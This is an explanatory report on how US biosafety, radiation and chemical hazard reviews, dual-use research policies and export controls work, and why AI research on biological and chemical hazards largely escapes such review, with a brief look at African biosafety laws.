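# Reviewing AI research for biological, chemical and radiological hazards

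## How hazardous research is reviewed today

In a research review, people who have no part in a proposed project examine it before it begins, and they can stop it or attach conditions to it. Universities and research hospitals in the United States run several such reviews. Institutional review boards protect the people who take part in studies, and other committees oversee the use of animals. Three further systems deal with hazardous material, one each for biological agents, radioactive substances and dangerous chemicals.

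Research on artificial intelligence (AI) usually gets no comparable hazard review. A university that requires a committee's approval before a scientist alters a pathogen will usually let the same scientist train an AI model on data about that pathogen, or test how well a model answers questions about it, without any review of the hazard. Anyone deciding whether to close that gap needs to know how the existing reviews work: where their authority comes from, what triggers them, who the reviewers are, what those reviewers can refuse, and what happens after an accident.

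### Terms

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause serious harm. For example, a study of how a virus escapes immunity can help people design a vaccine, but it can also help someone make a more dangerous virus. Calling research dual-use does not accuse the researchers of wrongdoing.

Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure to, or release of, harmful biological material, such as exposure through a torn glove. Biosecurity means preventing theft, misuse or deliberate release of harmful biological material or information. A missing vial is a biosecurity problem. The inclusion of information is important for AI, because a data file can raise a biosecurity concern even where there is no biological material. Specialists call a risk that arises from the spread of true information an information hazard.

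In silico research uses only computation. A group that designs a protein on a computer is working in silico until it makes the protein in a laboratory.

Biological AI models are trained on biological data, such as gene sequences or protein structures, while language models are trained mainly on text. Biological models typically return predictions or designs that a specialist must interpret. A language model can explain, plan and correct mistakes in ordinary words, which makes it useful to people with less training.

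Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means already available to them. An alarming answer gives little uplift if it only repeats what a library book contains. Answers that save a competent chemist six months of failed attempts may give a great deal, even if nothing in them looks alarming.

### Four kinds of AI research

AI research can bear on biological, chemical and radiological hazards in four ways.

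A group may train a model on hazard-related data, such as the genomes of viruses that infect people or measurements of how toxic compounds are. Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it.

A group may use an existing model to design something such as a protein, a candidate drug or a new material. The model may already be public, and the design may never be physically made.

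A group may test a model for dangerous capabilities by giving it questions or tasks that measure how much it would help someone who meant harm. The tests are meant to protect people, but the questions, the answers and even the scores can be sensitive.

Finally, a group may let a model direct laboratory work by choosing the next experiment and sending instructions to a person or automated equipment. Of the four kinds of AI research, this is the only one that always involves a laboratory, and so the only one sure to take place where an existing review might apply.

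### Biology: committees that rest on a funding condition

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, first issued safety guidelines for genetic engineering in 1976. The current version, published in April 2024 (NIH, 2024), applies to research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid molecules, which are roughly DNA or RNA that scientists have spliced together or synthesised, and copies of those molecules.

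The NIH Guidelines are a condition of funding, not a statute. An institution that accepts NIH money for research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid molecules must follow them in all such research that it conducts or sponsors. NIH's grant conditions, *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, also apply to both NIH-funded and other projects. A professor who funds an experiment with a private foundation's gift therefore needs the same approval as a colleague with a federal grant. If the institution fails to comply, NIH can suspend, limit or end its funding for the noncompliant project and for other research of this type at the institution. NIH can also require its own prior approval for any or all of the institution's recombinant projects. The Guidelines don't bind a company that takes no NIH money, though NIH encourages it to comply voluntarily.

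The local reviewing body is the institutional biosafety committee (IBC). Before it reviews a project, the lead scientist, called the principal investigator, makes a first risk assessment, starting with the organism's Risk Group. Risk Group 1 organisms do not cause disease in healthy adults. Risk Group 2 organisms cause disease that is rarely serious and can often be prevented or treated. Organisms in Risk Groups 3 and 4 cause serious or lethal disease. Prevention or treatment may exist for Group 3, but neither is usually available for Group 4. The investigator then considers how likely the planned procedures are to cause exposure and proposes a containment level from 1 to 4, which combines building design, equipment and working practice. The containment level does not always match the Risk Group. A weakened strain may need less containment than its parent, and a procedure that creates airborne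 droplets may need more. NIH describes risk assessment as "ultimately a subjective process", and the committee exists partly so that the assessment does not depend on one person's judgement.

The approval a project needs depends on its category. A small class of experiments needs approval from both the NIH Director and the IBC. Another small class, which includes work with the genes of very potent toxins, needs approval from NIH's Office of Science Policy and the IBC. Transfers of engineered genes into human participants need IBC approval, as does a broad middle category that includes most work with engineered organisms in Risk Groups 2 to 4. For the next category down, the investigator only has to notify the IBC when the experiment starts. Experiments in the lowest category are exempt.

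This scheme depends on when an experiment starts. Under the NIH Guidelines, research begins when someone puts the spliced or synthetic DNA or RNA into a cell, a virus or a living organism, a step that computation does not involve.

An institutional biosafety committee must have at least five members, who together have expertise in the technology and can judge the risk to public health and the environment. At least two must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. NIH suggests local health officials or people active in environmental concerns for these seats. A biological safety officer, the institution's specialist in containment, must sit on the committee if the institution works at containment level 3 or 4, grows engineered organisms in volumes above 10 litres, or works with gene drives (genetic elements that spread through a population faster than ordinary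 inheritance allows). Experts in plant or animal containment join when the research requires them. Members may not review a project in which they take part or have a direct financial interest, except to answer the committee's questions.

The committee independently assesses the containment level and examines the facilities, the procedures, and the training and expertise of the staff. For experiments on people, it also considers biosafety matters, such as whether a participant might shed an engineered virus. It approves projects that conform to the Guidelines, can withhold approval from those that do not, and reviews approved work periodically. It cannot authorise a type of experiment that the Guidelines do not explicitly cover until NIH has set a containment requirement.

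In a hypothetical case, a university group wants to insert the gene for a fluorescent protein into a Risk Group 2 bacterium so it can track the bacterium under a microscope. The investigator proposes containment level 2 and submits the plan to the committee. Because the host organism is in Risk Group 2, the work cannot start until the committee approves it. The committee checks the laboratory, finds that one staff member lacks the required training, and makes approval conditional on that training. If the group wanted only to grow the unaltered bacterium, the NIH Guidelines would not apply, because nobody would be handling engineered nucleic acid.

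No item in the committee's required review concerns what other people could do with the published results. A committee that kept strictly to the list could reject the fluorescent bacterium project over a faulty safety cabinet but would have no reason to ask about misuse. The list is a minimum, however, and NIH allows an institution to give its IBC duties beyond recombinant research. A university could therefore send AI projects to its IBC without any change in federal rules, although the membership requirements don't ensure that anyone on the committee could assess them.

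The institution must report significant problems, violations, and research-related accidents or illnesses to NIH within 30 days. According to the side-by-side comparison that NIH (2026) published with its proposed reforms, it must immediately report overt exposures at containment level 2, and overt or potential exposures at level 3 or 4.

The system has also become more open. Institutions must publicly post the approved minutes of committee meetings held since June 2025, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) page. CITI Program, a company that trains research staff, reports in *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements* that NIH also publishes the committees' membership.

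### The August 2026 draft

NIH intends to replace the Guidelines. On 19 August 2026 it published a draft policy for research involving biohazards, *Request for Comment* (2026), which would extend review well beyond genetic engineering.

The draft was not final in early October 2026. According to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, NIH will accept comments until 19 October and replace the Guidelines when it finalises the text. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026), a slide presentation from February, scheduled the final policy for autumn 2026. The new duties would begin six months after publication, so even if NIH keeps to that schedule, they could not take effect before spring 2027. Committees that meet this autumn still work under the 2024 Guidelines.

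The draft covers "all biomedical research, in laboratory settings, involving biohazards". A project comes within it if it poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves one of four things:

- wild-type (that is, unmodified) bacteria, viruses, fungi or parasites that cause human disease;
- genetically modified cells, viruses or organisms other than plants;
- toxins, prions and other self-aggregating proteins (misfolded proteins that spread their misfolding);
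- cells or organisms, again other than plants, that contain any of these.

The draft would require approval for work with the unaltered bacterium in the invented case, which the current Guidelines do not cover. It would no longer cover genetically modified plants. It would also apply to more institutions, because NIH support of any kind would bring an institution under the rules. At present, only NIH support for recombinant research does so.

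Authority would still come from funding, but NIH would have more control before research begins. A senior official would have to assure NIH in writing that the institution complies, and no covered research could take place until NIH approved the assurance. An assurance would last up to four years. At present, an institution registers its committee and sends in an annual update.

The minimum membership would stay at five, with two unaffiliated members. The conflict-of-interest rule would broaden to exclude a member with any conflict, not only a direct financial one. Approval would last at most three years, after which the investigator must submit the project again.

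The draft has three tiers of approval. NIH and the IBC must both approve research with emerging, novel or zoonotic agents (those that pass from animals to people) if the standard federal biosafety manual gives no Risk Group or minimum containment level for them. Both must also approve first requests to lower containment for Risk Group 3 or 4 agents. The full IBC must approve most other higher-risk work, including research with unmodified Risk Group 3 and 4 agents, modified organisms outside the low-risk classes, prions, and toxins on the federal list of select agents, which the government considers a threat to public, animal or plant health. For lower-risk work, such as research with unmodified Risk Group 2 agents or well-characterised cell lines, one member or a small group may approve on the committee's behalf and report the decision to the next full meeting. The current rules do not permit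 delegated review. This change is relevant to the design of AI project reviews because it lets a committee reserve its full meetings for the cases that need them.

Incident reporting would have two stages. The institution would notify NIH within 24 hours, or as soon as it becomes aware of the incident, and send a full report within 30 days. The duty would cover:

- any confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection;
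- any release that could put the community at risk;
- any incident at containment level 3 or 4, down to equipment failures where the backup system worked;
- exposures at level 2 that need treatment specific to the agent;
- breaches of the rules, such as working without approval.

The present rule on exposures already requires immediate notice. The proposal would change which events require it. At level 2, the range would narrow in one respect, because institutions would not have to report to NIH an exposure that needs only first aid. In exchange, NIH would require institutions to post all incident reports publicly for at least five years, including those that never go to NIH.

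The draft would also create a national centre to collect confidential, voluntary reports of near-misses. NIH would not use those reports for enforcement if the incident caused no infection and no release into the environment. The reasoning, familiar from other fields with rare and serious accidents, is that people report near-misses more freely when they cannot lose their funding for doing so.

The draft mentions AI only once, in its definition of a "novel agent or organism", which gives as an example organisms generated by "synthetic biology in conjunction with artificial intelligence". The definition would affect an AI-designed organism only once a group proposes to build it. The project would then go to the top tier if the organism is unlike anything in nature and the federal manual has no containment level for it. The committee would assess the sources of the genetic sequences, the functions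 they may encode, and whether the sequences might do more together than apart. The current Guidelines name only the first two as levels of analysis and mention combined effects as something to bear in mind. The committee would never review the model, its training data or the design file.

Misuse gets slightly more attention in the draft than before. IBC members would need to be able to determine biosecurity measures "when appropriate", and a problem with the inventory or security of a biological agent at level 3 or 4 would be a reportable incident if it could affect public health. Both provisions apply to laboratory work, which the draft defines as work inside containment facilities. NIH asked commenters to point out inadvertent gaps in oversight, and in silico research is an obvious candidate.

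### Radiation: a committee written into the licence

Holding most radioactive material in the United States requires a licence from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission or from a state that has taken over the Commission's role. A radiation safety committee gets its authority from that licence. This gives it a firmer legal basis than a biosafety committee has, because an institution can avoid the NIH rules by declining NIH money.

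A university with many laboratories will often hold a Type A licence of broad scope. A narrower licence specifies particular materials and uses, while a broad-scope licence allows the institution to approve individual uses itself, within limits. In return, the regulator asks for evidence that the institution can be trusted to do so. eCFR's *Requirements for the issuance of a Type A specific license* (title 10, section 33.13 of the Code of Federal Regulations) requires an applicant to have carried out a reasonable number of activities with byproduct material, the legal category that includes most radioactive substances used in research, and to have administrative controls sufficient to assure safe operation.

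The institution must appoint a radiological safety officer who is available for advice, and set up a radiation safety committee made up of people such as that officer, a representative of management, and people with training and experience in the safe use of radioactive material. The institution must also have procedures for controlling the purchase and use of the material and for evaluating the safety of each proposed use. The evaluation considers whether the facilities and equipment are adequate, what training and experience the user has, and how the user will handle the material. The committee must review, approve and record the evaluation before anyone uses the material.

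Every proposed use goes to the committee, which can refuse it. There are no exempt or notice-only categories, as there are in biology. The institution also controls purchasing, so it can keep the material from reaching a scientist who has no approval.

At Iowa State University, for example, the radiation safety committee sets policy for radioactive materials and radiation-producing devices. The vice president for research appoints the chair, and five colleges, including engineering and veterinary medicine, each send a representative. The committee must also have three members with expertise in radiation protection, one of whom is the radiation safety officer. The director of the university's research ethics office serves as the management representative. A quorum is five members and must include the chair and the safety officer or their alternates. The committee meets at least once a semester,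 and the safety officer carries out its directives between meetings.

Iowa is one of the states that issue their own licences. According to Iowa State University, the state health department gives broad-scope licences, which let organisations oversee their own work, only to those with considerable experience under narrower licences, a good inspection record, a programme varied enough to need the flexibility, and a structure able to review uses, users, facilities and procedures. The NIH system has no equivalent requirement, so a university can set up its first biosafety committee and begin approving experiments soon afterwards.

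The radiation model is weaker in one respect, because section 33.13 does not require a committee member from outside the institution. At Iowa State, every seat the university describes belongs to a college, a radiation specialist or management. The licensing authority and its inspectors provide the outside check. Section 33.13 also has no rule on incidents. Separate federal radiation rules and their state equivalents cover how lost material, excessive exposures and releases must be reported.

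### Chemistry: a plan and an officer

Chemical research has no counterpart to the institutional biosafety committee (IBC). The main federal rule is the laboratory standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), 29 CFR 1910.1450 (2018). FindLaw's copy, dated January 2025, has the same provisions.

OSHA's *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* is the federal baseline standard. It is employment law, so it applies to employers whose staff use hazardous chemicals in laboratories, whoever funds the research. According to an archived OSHA page, 25 states, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands ran their own workplace-safety programmes with OSHA's approval. Most of these programmes adopt standards identical to OSHA's, but some set different ones.

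The standard protects employees, whom it defines as people who work in a laboratory and may be exposed to hazardous chemicals on the job. This definition leaves out students who are not on the payroll. The standard also does not apply to laboratory uses with no potential for employee exposure; its examples are test strips and sealed kits. A chemist who designs a toxic compound on a computer and never makes it has no obligations under the standard, because the work exposes nobody.

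Each employer must write and carry out a Chemical Hygiene Plan. The plan sets out operating procedures, the criteria for choosing protective measures, checks on fume hoods, training, and arrangements for medical care. It must provide extra protection for work with particularly hazardous substances, which are certain carcinogens, reproductive toxins and chemicals with high acute toxicity. That protection may include a designated area, containment devices, and procedures for waste and decontamination. The employer must review the plan at least once a year.

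The plan must state when an operation, procedure or activity requires prior approval from the employer or the employer's designee, but the employer decides what needs it. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, gives work with a potentially explosive chemical as an example. The standard has no equivalent of the NIH categories, so it doesn't list experiments that always need approval. One university could require a formal review before work with a highly toxic compound while another left the decision to the investigator, and both could comply.

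The employer must also name the people responsible for the plan, including a Chemical Hygiene Officer and, "if appropriate", a Chemical Hygiene Committee. The officer is an employee with the training or experience to give technical guidance on the plan. An employer may give the officer or a committee the power to stop an experiment, but the standard does not require it. The standard also has no rules on a committee's size, expertise or independence.

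A separate provision covers new substances. If a laboratory makes a chemical for its own use and knows the composition, the employer must determine whether it is hazardous and, if so, train the staff accordingly. If the substance is a byproduct of unknown composition, the employer must assume that it is hazardous. This rule is sensible for unexpected reaction products and may prove useful to laboratories that make compounds an AI model has proposed, but it applies only once the substance exists.

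After a spill, leak, explosion or similar event that makes a hazardous exposure likely, the employer must offer the affected employee a free medical consultation. The employer must obtain a written opinion from the doctor and keep records of exposure measurements and consultations. The duty to report a death or serious injury comes from OSHA's general workplace rules, because the laboratory standard does not require employers to notify any outside body.

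The Wm. Jennings Bryan Dorn VA Medical Center, a hospital for military veterans, goes further. A single committee there reviews the safety of all studies, including the storage, use and disposal of chemicals, radioisotopes and microbes. According to Veterans Affairs' *Biosafety Committee* page, the committee must approve any laboratory study before it starts, regardless of who pays. This shows that a joint committee for different hazards can work in at least one hospital, although its approval is required only for laboratory studies.

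### The three systems side by side

Chemistry has the weakest review. A university must have a biosafety committee to do recombinant research with NIH support, and a radiation safety committee to hold a Type A broad-scope licence, but it can run a large chemistry department with only a safety plan and a safety officer. No one from outside the institution has to take part, and a type of chemical experiment needs approval only if the employer has put it on its own list. Unlike the NIH rules, the chemical standard binds private companies that take no public money, but it requires them only to protect their staff. A project in which an AI model deals with toxic compounds may therefore have no existing committee that could be extended to review it.

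All three systems deal mainly with accidents involving physical material, so their reviewers ask whether the cabinet, hood or shielding is adequate, whether staff have been trained, and who acts if something spills. The systems also cover security, through the biological safety officer's advice on laboratory security and controls on purchases of radioactive material, but the concern is still that someone might take a substance. A separate US policy of July 2026 on high-risk life-science research focuses more on what the research could produce, though it largely exempts purely computational work, according to Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*.

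| | Biology | Radiation | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Condition of NIH funding | Licence to hold radioactive material | Workplace-safety law |
| What triggers review | Putting engineered nucleic acids into organisms, cells or viruses, with some exemptions; under the draft, laboratory work with a wider range of biohazards | Each proposed use of the material | Whatever the employer's plan lists as needing prior approval |
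| Who reviews | IBC of at least five, two of them unaffiliated | Committee with a safety officer, a manager and trained users | Employer or designee; an officer is compulsory, a committee only "if appropriate" |
| Power to refuse | Yes, for work that needs approval | Yes, for every use | Only if the employer grants it |
| Incident reports to outside bodies | To NIH within 30 days, some at once; under the draft, notice within 24 hours and a full report within 30 days | Under separate radiation rules | None under the laboratory standard; general OSHA rules apply |
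| Main concern | Infection or release | Unsafe handling and exposure | Exposure of employees |
| Purely computational work | Outside | Outside | Outside |

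## Why AI research falls outside these reviews

Biosafety, radiation and chemical reviews start from the material someone handles, whereas dual-use policy addresses what other people could do with the results. Dual-use policy is therefore the most likely place to find a compulsory review of AI models. However, neither of the two dual-use policies the US government has issued since 2024 requires anyone to approve a model before a group trains it.

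### The 2024 policy: voluntary advice on computation

The first federal dual-use policy dates from 2012, and a companion policy in 2014 gave research institutions a role in the reviews. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged these with separate guidance on potential pandemic pathogens. It covered two categories of work with biological agents and toxins. Category 2, which received closer federal review, covered work with pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

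An institutional review entity (IRE) is the local body that reviews high-risk life-science research for misuse and other serious consequences. Under the 2024 policy, a federal department also reviewed Category 2 projects. Among other things, the department's reviewers had to make three findings that they could not reach by inspecting a laboratory: that the potential benefits justified the risks, that no equally effective method was safer, and that the researchers would communicate the results responsibly.

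Computational research appeared only in section 6.2.2, as voluntary guidance. The government encouraged institutions to oversee in silico research, whoever paid for it, if it could produce a model that directly enabled the design of a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential or of a novel biological agent or toxin. The institution would weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether to proceed, and where appropriate plan how to share the results and datasets. This amounts to a pre-development review, a risk-benefit review before anyone trains the model.

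Institutions could ignore the advice without breaking any rule. Section 6.2.2 does not specify who should do the reviewing or how to tell whether a model "directly" enabled a design, so institutions that followed the advice had to decide both for themselves.

Institutions also had little time to act on the advice. The policy took effect on 6 May 2025. In the same month President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. NIH announced immediate steps in response on 7 May, in its *Implementation Update* (2025). Few institutions probably had much reason to build a new kind of review on a policy that was due to be revised or replaced.

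### The July 2026 policy

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2024 policy. It is dated 20 July, but the administration released it on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

Its main subject is dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent properties that make it more dangerous. Federal money cannot support research with a biological agent that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, or runs a substantial risk of achieving one, if the research could also have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes are:

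- more harmful effects from the agent, which includes the creation of mirror organisms (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in nature);
- disruption of a beneficial immune response or of a vaccine's effectiveness;
- resistance to useful preventive measures or treatments, or an ability to evade detection;
- greater stability, transmissibility or ability to spread;
- a change in the hosts or tissues that the agent infects;
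- greater susceptibility in a human, animal or plant population;
- the generation or reconstruction of an eradicated or extinct agent.

This policy relies on judgement about outcomes rather than the lists of agents used in the earlier one. The government classes projects that fall short of the ban but could produce one of the seven outcomes as potential dangerous gain-of-function research. A project falls into this category if people with relevant expertise would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. Federal money can support a potential project only after a further review to make sure that the work will stay out of the banned category.

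The principal investigator must first state in writing whether a proposal meets either definition. If it might, the investigator and the IRE prepare an initial risk-benefit analysis before applying for funding. If an agency then considers funding the proposal, the investigator and the IRE must produce a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan, which can cover cybersecurity, access to laboratories and materials, and disclosure to journals before submission. Once the project is funded, the IRE checks the plan at least once a year.

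An IRE must have at least five members with enough life-science expertise to review this kind of research, and none may have a conflict of interest in it. The government encourages institutions to include local residents and IBC members but does not require it, nor does it require any member to understand AI.

The policy is unclear about which institutions need an IRE. One passage requires it of institutions that propose or support federally funded research with gain-of-function potential. The implementation section requires it of every research institution that receives any federal life-science funding. If the second version applies, most American research universities would, by early 2027, have a body that reviews misuse risks, even if nobody there works with dangerous pathogens.

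The full assessment goes to a single national panel, the independent third-party review body. Although it is called independent, the federal funding agencies set it up, and government officials sit on it alongside subject experts. The panel must have expertise in fields ranging from molecular biology to law enforcement, including cybersecurity. AI is not a required field, although the panel can add others. The panel should normally make its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 for an expedited review, and the funding agency then decides. The panel may also audit up to a quarter of each year's declarations that a project raises no concern.

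Researchers who discover that funded work may meet the definition of banned research must stop the work immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. After a violation, an institution or investigator can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. An agency may treat one researcher's violation as the employer's. Awards will also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which exposes false statements to liability under the False Claims Act, the main federal statute on fraudulent claims for public money.

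The policy addresses computation in two sentences. If a proposal includes plans to create or modify a biological agent in a way that meets either definition, the policy applies even if the idea came from in silico research. But it does not prohibit purely computational research, including work that develops models and software or uses them to design novel forms of biological agents, unless the research involves an entity of concern. This exception covers research in a country of concern and research outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. The government still had to draw up the new list of these entities. For the 2024 policy, *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) listed the countries of concern as North Korea, Iran, Russia, China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Syria and Venezuela.

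In a hypothetical case, a group at an American university with no foreign partners trains a model to predict how changes to a virus would affect immunity. The policy does not prohibit any of this work, even producing a file of proposed designs. A year later, the group applies for a grant to make one of the designs in the laboratory. The investigator must then declare the project, and the IRE and the national panel must review it. The reviewers can stop the experiment, but if the group has already posted the model's weights online, they cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

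Research that is "not prohibited" may still not be exempt from review. The U.S. government includes bioinformatics in its definition of life-science research, and an institution with federal funds must evaluate all its life-science research against the policy's definitions. A cautious university could conclude that it should at least look at a modelling project and record the result. The record would usually be short, because both gain-of-function definitions require research "with a biological agent", and a sequence file does not obviously count as one.

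### Progress by mid-November 2026

Counted from 20 July, the policy set three deadlines:

- By 18 October, the funding agencies had to establish the national review panel, which would then write its own charter, procedures and criteria.
- By 17 November, the agencies had to issue guidance to research institutions, and the Director of National Intelligence and three cabinet secretaries had to establish the list of entities of concern.
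- By 16 January 2027, institutions must have their IREs, a designated contact official and annual training in place, and departments should have written the new terms into their awards.

There is little public evidence that the agencies met the first two deadlines. The Congressional Research Service's briefing, updated on 16 November, describes the policy but doesn't mention a panel, a list or any agency guidance. A summary published the next day by the law firm Jones Day (2026) also mentions no guidance in its entry on the policy. Neither account was meant to track deadlines, and both appeared too early to include guidance released at the last minute, so an institution should ask its funding agency. In the meantime, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* keeps potential gain-of-function projects paused until NIH sets its own requirements.

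Under the policy, OSTP was also to convene an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov, a news site on government technology, put this monitoring in its headline, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. The policy does not set a deadline for the group, list its members or require it to publish anything. The Congressional Research Service does not mention the group, and whether it has met is unconfirmed.

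On 5 November the White House released a national screening policy for synthetic DNA. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop synthesis equipment only from certified suppliers, who check both the customer and the sequence. This check, too, comes when a design is about to be physically made. Concern about AI helped to shape the policy, but the Congressional Research Service notes that its duties fall on suppliers and customers and not necessarily on the developers of AI models.

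### Testing the explanations

The simplest explanation for the gap is that the existing reviews, like NIH's draft, are triggered only by physical materials, so an AI model does not trigger them.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because dual-use reviewers were already judging knowledge. One stated purpose of the 2024 policy was to reduce the risk that someone would use a project's knowledge or information to do harm. The 2026 policy counts an information hazard among the consequences that matter, and it requires investigators to consider informational risks as well as biological and physical ones. A virologist's experiment can therefore face review because of what the paper would reveal, while a model that could reveal the same thing does not face review unless laboratory work follows. Both policies use physical work with an agent to decide which projects reviewers see, even when the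 concern is information. Officials had an alternative, since in 2024 they described a review that could begin without any material, but they made it optional.

Funding largely explains why companies' AI research falls outside these reviews. An AI developer that takes no federal research money and holds no radioactive material answers to no federal research funder or licensing authority. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States has no overarching biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties beyond the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain agents and toxins. Congress has not created broad powers to regulate AI either, so much depends on the safety frameworks companies write for themselves. According to a footnote in the July policy, stopping dangerous gain-of-function research at every US entity would require another law.

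A university biologist who uses a federal grant to train a model depends on the same funding as a colleague who grows viruses, and an agency could attach a condition to either grant. The U.S. government already sets conditions that extend to work it doesn't fund. An institution that receives federal life-science funding must also identify potential gain-of-function research that others pay for and report it every year. An AI company would come under the same policy if it accepted a federal award for life-science research.

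The existing committees would struggle with AI projects. An IBC can judge whether a safety cabinet is adequate, but its members may not know whether a change in training data makes a model more dangerous. IREs are better placed because they already consider how others might misuse a result, but they may also lack anyone who understands machine learning. However, a committee's membership depends on the work the rules assign to it. NIH requires an IBC to include plant or animal specialists when the research calls for them, and it could require a machine-learning specialist in the same way. The shortage of suitable people is a real obstacle to setting up a review, but it only weakly explains why the government did not order one.

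The lack of an agreed measure of hazard is a more persuasive explanation. A biosafety committee can begin with an organism's Risk Group, but there is no comparable scale for models. The Congressional Research Service points out that an AI-generated design may not work, and that someone has to make and test it to find out. The developer of a design tool may therefore not know how dangerous the tool is. A compulsory threshold is hard to write because a low one would cover routine protein modelling, while a high one might miss a small specialised model trained on dangerous data. Still, the July policy lets experts decide what counts as a non-trivial likelihood without giving them a number, and NIH accepts that biological risk assessment is subjective. Officials could have trusted experts to judge models too, although those experts would have had far less experience to draw on.

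Openness in computing research probably explains some of the resistance to review. Computer scientists often post papers, code and weights online without waiting for a journal, and a committee that delayed release would disrupt that practice. But biologists value openness too. In the 2024 policy, the U.S. government described open communication of life-science research as vital to science and still required reviews of some of that research. Early release matters more for the timing of review, because a committee that meets after the weights are public can no longer decide whether to release them.

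The remaining explanation is that officials deliberately exempted computational work. The July clause is good evidence for this, because the drafters named computational models, software and the design of novel agents and then declined to prohibit them. The exception for entities of concern is weaker evidence. It shows that officials could restrict funding for computational work when they chose, but it may only repeat the policy's general ban on funding life-science research that involves such entities.

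The motive for the clause is harder to establish, because the policy gives no reason for it. Nextgov's coverage of the policy mentioned the administration's Genesis Mission, a programme launched in November 2025 to speed up research with AI, whose priorities include biotechnology. It also noted that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had warned that AI could help malicious people make pathogens. Officials therefore knew of the hazard but also had a reason to favour the research. The promise of a monitoring group suggests that they may have wanted to postpone the question, and OSTP need not revisit the policy for up to four years.

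Whether the government meant to exempt computational research or only to wait, it could have required a review at federally funded universities but did not. That choice is the best-supported explanation for why those universities have no such requirement. It is also the easiest to reverse, because an agency could change its grant conditions without waiting for Congress. In a *Nature* article included in a November digest by Homeland Security Newswire, the virologists Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey propose that dual-use policies should reflect emerging risks from AI.

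### Export controls

Export controls apply to information even when no material is involved, and they bind companies and universities regardless of who funds the work. Both dual-use policies left these controls in force. The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses, along with many ordinary commercial items. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military items and related technical data. The control lists include certain pathogens, toxins, chemicals and equipment, as well as some of the technology needed to develop or produce them.

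Sending controlled technology abroad can require a licence, and so can releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States. The Export Administration Regulations treat such a release as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. US permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

An AI project could come under these rules if its code, weights or outputs contain controlled technology. Classification depends on what the file contains and what the lists cover at the time, so training on biological data does not by itself determine it. An exporter who knows that a recipient will use an item for chemical or biological weapons may need a licence even if the item is not on a list.

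Two exclusions in the Export Administration Regulations cover most academic work. The first is for unclassified technology and software, which generally fall outside the rules once they are available to the public without limits on further sharing. A model that anyone may download and share would usually qualify. The second is for fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. This exclusion covers the information that the research produces, but not physical samples or controlled information that a sponsor supplies at the start. The arms regulations have a similar exclusion, but it applies only to research at accredited American institutions of higher learning.

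An export-control check is a poor substitute for a hazard review. The officer checks whether the information is controlled and who will receive it, but nobody weighs the project's benefits against its risks. Results that are published in full are generally no longer subject to export controls, even if a hazard reviewer would have advised against publishing them.

If a review body restricts publication, the project can also lose its status as fundamental research, and with it the exclusion. Researchers will usually lose the exclusion if they let a sponsor decide whether they may publish. Under the Export Administration Regulations, they keep it if the sponsor only checks briefly for its own confidential information or to protect a patent, but they can lose it if they are required to withhold results for national-security reasons. The July policy makes this loss more likely because a risk mitigation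 plan can limit technology transfers and information sharing, and an agency can make those limits a condition of funding.

The answer is less clear when a university's own committee imposes a restriction. It may depend on the committee's reasons and on whether the researchers remain free to publish. The committee should consult the university's export-control office before it sets the restriction, since the office may have to classify whatever the team withholds.

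If a project loses the exclusion, someone has to check whether it needs a licence. Suppose a team includes two people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, and a committee tells the team to publish its paper but keep the model's weights private. If the weights contain controlled technology, the university may need a licence before those two people can keep using the weights they helped create. The question would probably not have arisen if the committee had allowed unrestricted release. A review body should plan for the extra paperwork that restricting release can create.

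### Rules outside the United States

Rules in other countries help to test the explanations because they do not depend on American grants or White House decisions. Masisi, Amougou and colleagues (2026), in *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence*, examined biosafety laws, AI strategies and regional frameworks in Africa. They found none that explicitly required researchers to disclose AI-assisted biological design, computational optimisation of sequences, or machine-learning tools used to plan experiments. They selected documents for relevance rather than reviewing all of them, so they may have missed such a rule.

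The biosafety laws in the review centre on organisms. South Africa's act on genetically modified organisms regulates their production, use and release but provides no way to evaluate a sequence designed on a computer before someone synthesises it. Ethiopia's law applies mainly to imports, exports, transit, contained use and environmental release. Nigeria went further than most in 2019, when it gave its biosafety agency authority over gene editing and synthetic biology, but the researchers found no duty there to disclose the use of AI.

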